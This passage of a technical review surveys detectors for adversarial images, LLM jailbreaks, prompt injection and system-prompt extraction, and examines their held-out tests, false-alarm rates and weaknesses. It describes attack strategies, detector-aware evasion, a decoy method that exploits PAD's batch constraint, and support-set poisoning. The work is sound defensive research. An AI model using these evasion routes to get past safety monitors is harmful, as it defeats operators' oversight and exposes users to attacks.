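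Piet and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. When they started from one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while a detector retrained on human labels caught 99.8%. With the same one-week start and monthly retraining, the self-trained detector caught 95.6%, almost exactly the same as with no retraining.

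Detection rates also depended on the type of model. In one version, Piet and colleagues froze the language model and retrained only its final layer. Retrained on human labels, this version caught 99.9% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Retrained on its own labels, it caught 95.6%, slightly less than the 96.4% it caught without retraining.

The dataset may also make jailbreaks seem to change more slowly than they do. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks combine 76 exploits from the JailbreakChat website with different harmful requests, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average. Piet and colleagues drew ten of these jailbreaks for each day, favouring exploits that were popular or gaining votes. Once the detector has labelled an exploit correctly, later copies are easy to detect. The dataset also leaves out attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks written for a single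 request, which may change differently.

To test a sudden change in attacks, Piet and colleagues used two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that are absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that produced a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

For such cases they built a second system, called active monitoring, which needs no examples of jailbreaks for training. It works on prompts to which the model has already given a harmful answer:

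1. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
2. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text, each asking for a different type of harm.
3. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the ordinary jailbreaks in the dataset, it did worse than the self-trained detector, catching 95.9% of the successful ones at a 1% false positive rate. It also acts too late to block the first attack, but it can give a defender the first examples of a new jailbreak, which Rapid Response and every few-shot detector require.

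### Comparing prompts with stored examples

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) introduced JDPI, a jailbreak detector that also uses prototypes but is trained without episodes. They first fine-tune a text encoder on pairs of prompts, so that two harmful prompts or two harmless ones get similar features and a mixed pair gets different ones. They then divide each class into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype. They score a new prompt by its distances to the nearest harmful and the nearest harmless prototype, using the same softmax as a prototypical network.

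JDPI uses between 624 and 7,919 labelled prompts, depending on the dataset, to train the encoder and build the prototypes, whereas PAD makes a prototype from one or five examples of a new attack. JDPI needs more labelled prompts to set its threshold. Its prototypes then stay fixed, so it doesn't adapt to new attacks.

Qiu and Li compared JDPI with a logistic regression that used features from the same encoder and had its own additional training set of 2,880 to 36,000 prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same dataset, JDPI was less accurate by 0.3 points on two datasets of prompts and 1.8 points on a dataset of questions with answers. They then trained both detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. JDPI was more accurate in eight of these 12 transfers and led by 1.59 points on average.

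Two transfers account for about 80% of that lead. Both used training data from TomGibbs, a dataset of conversations with encoded requests, and JDPI led by 9.59 points on one target dataset and 5.74 on another. Its average lead in the other ten transfers was about 0.4 points. TomGibbs also gave the regression by far its smallest training set, so prototypes may be most useful when labelled data is scarce, though it is hard to be sure from one small dataset.

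The improvement may also come more from the threshold than from how well JDPI ranks prompts, since its average AUC was only 0.0055 higher than the regression's. On average, JDPI wrongly flagged 33% of harmless prompts, compared with 47% for the regression, but it missed 26% of harmful ones, compared with 17%. These error rates would make either detector unusable on a new dataset.

A more direct test of few-example detection would keep JDPI's encoder and add one prototype built from a few examples of a new jailbreak. This test would also show whether features learned from one set of jailbreaks can represent another, which is the main question for PAD.

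Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, built a detector, MAAG, that does add new examples. They modelled it on the immune system, which responds faster to an infection it has encountered before. MAAG reads the protected model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt, then retrieves the most similar activations from a store of earlier attacks and harmless prompts. It averages the retrieved attack activations and harmless activations separately, which produces a new pair of prototypes for each prompt, and labels the prompt by whichever prototype is closer.

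MAAG then checks this first label by having one language model draft an answer to the prompt and another judge whether the draft is safe and appropriate. It stores the result in its memory for later comparisons. Like Piet and colleagues' detector, MAAG learns from its own labels, but the drafted answer gives it a second source of evidence.

The abstract reports 98% accuracy, which is well above most of the detailed results. Over six attacks, MAAG's accuracy averages between 70% and 93%, depending on the protected model. "Accuracy" here is evidently the share of attacks caught, because MAAG's accuracy and F1 are related exactly as they would be if every test prompt were an attack. A detector that flagged every prompt would therefore score 100%, however many false alarms it raised. Leng and colleagues test harmless prompts separately and report few false alarms.

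MAAG's ablation raises doubts about how much the memory helps. The ablation appears to use Llama 2 7B, the protected model on which MAAG did worst.

| Version of MAAG | Average over six attacks | Request divided into parts | Encoded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Without the memory comparison | 71% | 75% | 88% |
| Without the drafted answer | 50% | 55% | 0% |

Removing the memory comparison lowered the detection rate on four attacks but raised it on the two in the table, and the average hardly changed. On this model, only the drafted answer is clearly indispensable, though Leng and colleagues conclude that both stages are. The memory may be more useful against repeated attacks. Over ten rounds of them, MAAG improved if it could update its memory and stayed about the same if it couldn't.

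### Holding out whole types of attack

The transfer tests so far mostly use variants of known jailbreaks, or datasets that differ in many ways at once. Three recent studies instead left whole types of attack out of training, then tested the detector on those types without giving it any examples.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) held out five types of jailbreak, one at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did the same with four families of attacks meant to extract an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote. Akhi held out three types of prompt injection together.

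| Study | What the detector examines | What the researchers withheld | Share of withheld attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayan and colleagues | Similarities between the queries in a session | Each of four attack families in turn | 99.9–100% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | The text of one prompt | Each of five persuasion strategies in turn | 92–100% |
| Akhi | The text of one prompt | Disguised, divided and foreign-language attacks, all together | About 45% |

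#### Attacks with the same pattern of queries

Nayan and colleagues' detector, AdvGuard, transfers almost perfectly because the four attack families produce similar patterns of queries. Each one sends many reworded versions of a question until the application reveals its instructions. AdvGuard builds a graph of each session by linking every query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. A neural network then classifies the graph from the strength and arrangement of its links, without using the queries' text. A new attack that repeatedly rewords a question produces a similar graph, whatever the question is.

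AdvGuard's graph stage starts only when a group contains at least 30 related queries, and a separate text classifier handles smaller groups. The held-out test therefore doesn't show whether AdvGuard can detect a new attack that succeeds with one prompt. The test also seems easier than normal use. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary queries in their main experiment, the complete system missed up to 9% of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries, although that experiment didn't hold out any attack family.

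#### Jailbreak types that share vocabulary

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When the training and test data contained the same types of jailbreak, the model missed 1.7% of the jailbreaks. When they left one type out of the training data, the miss rate depended on the type.

| Held-out type | Group | Missed |
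|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is a superior model | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Claiming special access rights | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | Privilege escalation | 4% |
| Character role play | Pretending | 4% |
| Moral argument for breaking the rules | Ethical appeal | 8% |

The first three types belong to the same group, so holding out one leaves two similar types in the training data. The detector missed the most attacks from the type that Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct. They conclude that the detector is less likely to catch jailbreaks that are less like known ones. Five types are too few to establish this, but the conclusion agrees with the results for images.

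Some of the held-out attacks were probably not new to the detector. Hawkins and colleagues had labelled only a few hundred jailbreaks by type and used classifiers with just over 80% accuracy to label the rest. If a classifier mistook a moral argument for role play, that prompt stayed in the training data when they held out moral arguments. A jailbreak can also use several strategies at once, which makes the types hard to separate cleanly.

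Jailbreaks of different types also share a lot of vocabulary. The most common keywords in the jailbreak prompts included "openai", "ethical" and "guidelines", as expected in prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its developer's rules. A detector that has learned to recognise this vocabulary can catch a new strategy that uses it, but would probably do worse on a jailbreak that never mentioned rules or chatbots.

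#### Attacks that change the form of the text

The attack types Akhi withheld change the text, which is the detector's only input. One type disguises the malicious instruction, for example by encoding it. Another splits the instruction into parts for the target model to reassemble, and the third uses other languages. The detector is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a variant of BERT.

Akhi wrote the dataset of 5,441 prompts so that a detector can't find the attacks just by looking at where an instruction appears. Most prompts consist of a task, such as summarising, and a quoted document, with an extra instruction either inside the document or after it. Both malicious and harmless instructions occur in both places.

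With a random split of the training data, the detector was 100% accurate. About 70% of the test prompts in that split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, so the score is weak evidence of how it handles new attacks. On a test set with the three withheld types, accuracy fell to 75.5%. A detector that labeled every prompt in that set malicious would have been 66.0% accurate.

Detection rates varied widely by attack type. The detector caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on. Among the withheld types, it caught 88% of the divided instructions but only 18% of those disguised by encoding, probably because dividing an instruction leaves most of its words readable, whereas encoding removes the words the detector has learned to recognise. It also caught six of eight attacks in other languages, but that sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

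More training data of the same types didn't help. Accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the training prompts and 75.5% with all of them. Image detectors trained on nine attacks face the same problem. A published detector from the company ProtectAI, built on the same DeBERTa model, caught all the disguised attacks. Akhi thinks the ProtectAI detector's training data covered more types.

Akhi added 24 examples of the missing attack types to the training data, 15 disguised and 9 divided, and tested on the remaining attacks of those two types along with the harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, and using 48 or 120 examples gave no further improvement. The gain also held for attacks whose introductory phrases and encodings were absent from the 24 examples. This result came from ordinary fine-tuning, which makes it harder to argue for episodic training, at least when the defender can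 retrain the whole detector.

The detector had learned a cruder rule than those scores suggest. Akhi wrote 200 more prompts in new formats, and half of them contained harmless instructions.

| Type of prompt in a new format | Labelled correctly without the 24 examples | Labelled correctly with them |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised, malicious | 23% | 96% |
| Disguised, harmless | 92% | 9% |
| Divided, malicious | 96% | 100% |
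| Divided, harmless | 77% | 35% |

After training on the 24 examples, the detector flagged nearly every disguised prompt, including harmless ones. The training examples included no disguised harmless prompts, so the detector could separate the classes by the disguise alone. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar shortcut, based on position in a conversation, and finds that adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduces it. The same remedy should be easy to apply to disguised prompts, because a defender who has a few encoded attacks can encode some ordinary requests in the same way and label them harmless.

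## Rare attacks, false alarms and attackers who know the detector

In the test episodes for MetaAdvDet and PAD, half of the queries are adversarial. An operator's traffic might contain one attack in a thousand inputs, so a detector that does well on the episodes could be close to useless there.

### What the base rate does to a good score

PAD's five-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.9%. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 88.9% of adversarial inputs and 88.9% of clean ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would catch about 89 of the 100 adversarial ones and wrongly flag about 11,089 of the 99,900 clean ones, so under 1% of its alarms would be real.

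The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks caught and f is the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, half of the alarms are real only if f is about a thousandth of d.

The operator can raise the threshold, but this also lets more attacks through. The table shows how many, assuming that the detector's scores for clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width and that its accuracy on balanced data is 88.9%.

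| False positive rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 clean inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 89 | 11,089 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 55 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 100 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these detection rates would need to be measured. The benchmark is too small to do that at the strictest threshold, a false positive rate of 0.01%. Its 1,000 test episodes contain 15,000 clean queries, but these come from only 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, of which about one would cause a false alarm at that rate.

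The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged inputs. Rejecting 11% of legitimate inputs would be unacceptable in most products, but sending them to a slower second detector might be practical. The share of inputs that are attacks also varies by application. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* assumes that 1% of the texts an AI agent reads contain an attack, and describes this as higher than estimates for web pages but close to the rate in résumés. At 1%, about 7% of the alarms in the first row would be real.

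### Unbalanced and mixed batches

The full version of PAD raises more false alarms when attacks are rare, because its Sinkhorn step assigns half of each batch to the adversarial class. The calculation above doesn't apply to it, since that calculation assumes the detector's error rates stay the same when attacks are rare. If a batch of 30 queries contains one attack, PAD flags about 15 queries, at least 14 of them falsely. With 1 attack in 1,000 inputs, 97% of batches of 30 contain no attack, and PAD would still flag about half of their images.

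Re-estimating the class centres makes this worse, because the adversarial centre moves towards queries that are nearly all clean. With Hu and colleagues' weighting, that centre would end up among clean images, and PAD would lose most of the information about the attack from the labelled example.

Liu and colleagues list PAD's assumption that classes are equal in size as a limitation, but they don't measure its effect. Research on object recognition gives an idea of how large the effect could be. In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on episodes with five classes and 75 queries, with class sizes that varied at random. Each class made up 20% of the queries on average, and typically between about 8% and 32%. One of the methods was Hu and colleagues' PT-MAP, from which PAD takes its Sinkhorn step. The table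 gives one-shot and five-shot accuracy on MiniImagenet with a ResNet-18.

| Method | How it uses the other queries | Balanced queries | Unbalanced queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | Ignores them | 63.0% / 80.1% | About the same |
| PT-MAP | Fixes each class's share | 76.9% / 85.3% | 60.1% / 67.1% |
| TIM | Penalises unequal shares | 71.8% / 83.9% | 67.3% / 79.8% |
| LaplacianShot | Encourages similar queries to share a label | 70.1% / 82.1% | 65.4% / 81.6% |

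PT-MAP scores best in the balanced test but loses 17 to 18 points in the unbalanced one, falling below SimpleShot, which labels each query independently. *Prototypes-oriented Transductive Few-shot Learning with Conditional Transport* (2023) also found sharp drops in most transductive methods, which it calls a "performance cliff". *A Maximum Log-Likelihood Method for Imbalanced Few-Shot Learning Tasks* (2022) notes that PT-MAP's Sinkhorn step explicitly uses the fact that the test is balanced.

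PAD could lose more than this on real traffic, because an attack detector's batches normally contain only one class. Veilleux and colleagues avoided extreme imbalance because they thought such batches would be unlikely in practice.

It also rules out some of the remedies from object recognition. Veilleux and colleagues' method, α-TIM, tolerates classes of unequal size and reached 67.4% with one example and 82.5% with five. But it still penalises putting every query in one class, even though that is correct for a clean batch. A safer choice is the version of PAD that labels each image independently, which loses little accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it has five examples.

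MetaAdvDet may have a milder form of the same problem if its batch normalisation uses statistics from the queries. MAML normally does this, and it lost 3.8 points with one example and 5.0 with five in Veilleux and colleagues' unbalanced test.

Mixed attacks, another limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, can cause PAD to misclassify images even without the Sinkhorn step. Suppose clean images have features near (0,0), warped images near (6,0) and images with faint noise near (0,2). If the support set contains equal numbers of both attacks, the adversarial prototype is at (3,1), where there are no images. A noisy image is at a squared distance of 4 from the clean prototype and 10 from the adversarial one, so PAD's nearest-prototype version labels it clean. The half-and-half constraint would lower the threshold enough to catch the noisy images if half of the batch were adversarial. When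 attacks are rare, a separate prototype for each attack is better.

### Thresholds on real traffic

Operators normally choose a threshold by running the detector on harmless inputs and allowing a fixed share of false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such thresholds are reliable for jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activations or gradients. They used four of these detectors and a simpler text-based one, with four language models and twelve jailbreak families.

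Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, the detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, one of the two sets of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%. Few-shot image detectors could have a similar problem, since their clean examples come from the same curated datasets as the test images.

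Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK then missed nearly all the attacks in some families. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of SAA prompts, which add a suffix to a harmful request, although its AUC for them was 0.918. The two figures are compatible. If every attack scored higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks.

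At a false positive rate of about 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama 3 had the highest average AUC, 0.962, but caught 17.4% of attacks and flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained weekly did far better at a false positive rate of 0.1%, though mostly on copies of known jailbreaks.

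MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. In another experiment, similar to adding a support set, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA, then reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms.

| Protected model | SAA caught, before / after | Average of the other 11 families, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% / 71% | 61% / 56% |
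| Llama 3 | 0.2% / 100% | 79% / 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% / 100% | 56% / 49% |
| Mistral | 44% / 32% | 47% / 10% |

On three models, the new examples closed the gap but lowered detection of other attacks by 5 to 7 points. On Mistral, they lowered detection of every attack, including SAA. This is direct evidence, though from a different kind of detector, that examples of one attack can weaken detection of others, an effect the image benchmarks can't measure. An operator who adds examples of a new attack should therefore retest the detector on the old attacks.

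### Cues that stand in for the attack

A detector can also score well by recognising something that happens to accompany attacks in the test data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath study linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's hidden activations. The probes flag text that may contain injected instructions when AI agents read emails, files and web pages.

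In the standard test, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so injections tend to come at different points from them and have longer text. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on just seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths. Without using the words or the model's activations, it reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98, close to that of the probes. Its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when they compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection.

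They fixed much of the problem by adding two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows medians over six language models before and after this change, with the same type of classifier.

| Share flagged | Familiar applications, before / after | New applications, before / after |
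|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% / 17% | 39% / 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% / 11% | 81% / 10% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% / 96% | 89% / 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent, at a stricter threshold | 91% / 95% | 69% / 82% |

The examples have to match closely. Training on clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% in familiar applications, while training on the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Training on look-alikes in one format gave only partial protection against false alarms in other formats, and the probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two other attack formats.

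The repair can greatly reduce checking. With attacks in 1% of texts and the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million texts to a second check, while the repaired one would send 74,000. At one second per text, those checks would take about 88 and 21 hours. A strict threshold removes much of this difference. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of a new application's normal texts, the standard probe caught 87% of the successful attacks and the repaired one caught 74%, with a similar amount of checking. An operator with plenty of ordinary traffic should therefore try adjusting the threshold first.

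Image detectors could use the same remedy if each attacked image in a training episode came with its unaltered original, as in SimCat's training data.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

Both main image papers test attacks that take the detector into account. They combine the classifier and the detector into one model with an extra "adversarial" output, then run the C&W attack on it, so a successful image must fool both.

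The two papers differ in which version of the detector the attacker sees. Ma and colleagues attack MetaAdvDet's master network before it has adapted to any support set. Liu and colleagues attack the detector after it has adapted to each episode, which is a harder test. In both papers, the detector then adapts to one or five labelled examples of the images that fooled it and is scored on the rest.

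On CIFAR-10, MetaAdvDet's F1 was 0.548 with one example and 0.607 with five. Both are below the 0.667 it would get by calling every image clean, and an F1 of 0.607 could mean any accuracy from 44% to 72%, so these scores don't show that the detector works at all. An ordinary detector scored lower, at 0.459 and 0.527. MetaAdvDet did much better on handwritten digits, at 0.920 and 0.990, but the shortcut based on image categories may be available to it there.

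PAD's scores of 90.3 and 91.5 in its own test look odd next to the results against oblivious attackers. The table gives one-shot and five-shot F1 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, all from Liu and colleagues' experiments.

| Detector | Oblivious attacker, held-out attacks | Detector-aware attacker, C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0 / 51.4 | 50.3 / 52.5 |
| MetaAdvDet | 60.5 / 72.2 | 60.9 / 69.9 |
| PACA | 74.1 / 79.0 | 77.5 / 82.4 |
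| PAD | 85.3 / 88.9 | 90.3 / 91.5 |

Attackers apparently gain almost no advantage from knowing about the detector, and PAD does better against them. One likely reason is that PAD's training attacks include C&W but not the attacks in the middle column. An image that must fool two networks may also need larger changes, which are easier to detect once the defender has an example. A fair comparison would test the detectors on ordinary C&W images in the same episodes.

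The more important reason is that the test ends before the attacker can respond to the adapted detector. After an attack, the defender collects labelled examples and the detector adapts, but it is then scored on images designed to fool its previous version. The results are useful evidence that the detector can recover from an attack it has seen. However, a real attacker could run the same attack again on the adapted detector, and neither paper tests this.

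A better test would repeat the cycle for many rounds and record, in each one, how many attacks get through before the detector adapts, how many examples the defender needs, and how much the attacker has to change the image. The defender is making progress if the attacker has to make ever larger changes. If the attacker succeeds as easily in the tenth round as in the first, the detector is catching only the attacks it has already adapted to. Research on the newer prompt detectors has a similar gap. Tehabsim and colleagues exclude attackers who optimise against the detector, as do Kale and Vishwanath, though both papers cite earlier work in which such attackers made a model's internal activations look harmless.

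PAD processes inputs in batches and reserves half of each batch for the adversarial class. An attacker who knows this and controls several inputs in a batch could also use conspicuous ones as decoys to fill that half, so that a fainter attack would be classed as clean. PAD's tests don't cover this attack.

### Who labels the support set

Before few-shot detection can work on a new attack, someone has to find and label an example of it. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, a person checking inputs at random has to look at about 1,000 to find one and 5,000 to find five. At ten seconds per input, this takes almost three hours for one example and 14 hours for five, and the attack continues in the meantime. It takes longer if several kinds of attack are in use or if the changes are too faint to see.

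A reviewer can find attacks faster by checking only the inputs that an existing detector flags. In the opening calculation, about one in 126 alarms is a real attack. But this method finds only attacks that the detector already catches some of the time, which are the ones it least needs new examples of.

The base rate affects human labels too. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a reviewer wrongly labels 1% of clean inputs adversarial, then about ten of every 1,000 inputs will be mislabeled as attacks, alongside at most one real attack. The adversarial example in a one-shot support set drawn from those labels would probably be a clean image. A second review of each suspected attack would remove most of these mistakes. A wrong label could do more damage for language models, because Peng and colleagues' method generates up to 1,000 variants of each example and trains on all of them.

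### When an attacker corrupts the support set

An attacker who can influence the support set may not need to evade the detector. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, studied such attacks on object recognition and believed they were the first to try to detect them. Their attacker knows the classifier's weights and subtly alters all five support images of one class. The images still look like that class to a person, but the classifier assigns genuine members of the class to other classes. The altered images usually still worked when the other classes and the queries changed.

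Checking whether the support images of a class resemble one another fails as a safeguard, because altered images resemble one another at least as closely as clean ones do. In their follow-up paper, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) hid one image of a class and classified it using the other four. For a prototypical network on MiniImagenet, accuracy was 68% with clean images and over 99% with altered ones.

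Their detector instead tests whether the agreement survives filtering:

1. Set aside one of the five support images.
2. Filter the other four, for example with a network trained to reconstruct images while preserving their features.
3. Classify the fifth image twice, using the unfiltered images and then the filtered ones.
4. Flag the support set if the classifier's outputs change by more than a threshold.

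Filtering barely affects clean images but disrupts the attacker's changes. In the 2020 paper, the AUC was between 0.974 and 0.999 across two classifiers and two datasets. Comparing only the predicted labels instead of the full outputs was much less reliable.

The 2021 paper added prototypical networks, weaker attacks and more filters. With prototypical networks, the AUC was 0.999 against PGD. Against a variant of C&W, it was 0.973 on one dataset and 0.942 on the other. Detection was worse when the attacker altered only one of the five images. One time in five, that image is set aside and never filtered. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging over all five ways of splitting the set, and note that altering a single image also does less damage to the classifier.

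This method would be hard to apply to MetaAdvDet or PAD. It needs at least two examples per class, so it can't check a one-shot support set. It also assumes that untampered support images are clean, whereas half of an attack detector's support set is supposed to be adversarial. Filtering would probably disrupt those images too, so the method would raise false alarms on untampered support sets. It might still work for the clean half.

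Another approach limits how much damage corrupted examples can do. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a few-shot classifier called LeFCert. For each class, LeFCert measures the distances from a query to the support examples, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest.

Suppose four clean examples are at distances 2, 2, 3 and 3 from a query, and an attacker controls a fifth. Placing the fifth at a distance of 40 raises the ordinary average from 2.5 to 10. If the classifier discards the smallest and largest distances before averaging, the average stays between 2.33 and 2.67 wherever the attacker puts the fifth example. If the other class's average is always above 2.67, the attacker can't change the query's label.

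Lai and colleagues report that LeFCert correctly labeled 92% of test images from Tiered-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, with proof that the labels wouldn't change if an attacker replaced any three support examples. An earlier method reached 70%. Part of this robustness comes from comparing images with the text of the class names, which the attacker can't alter. A defender has no description of a newly appeared attack that is as useful as a class name like "dog".

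Discarding extreme distances also uses up examples. LeFCert's test on small photographs used ten examples per class. A defender with only one example of a new attack can't discard any, and has to wait for more to get this protection.
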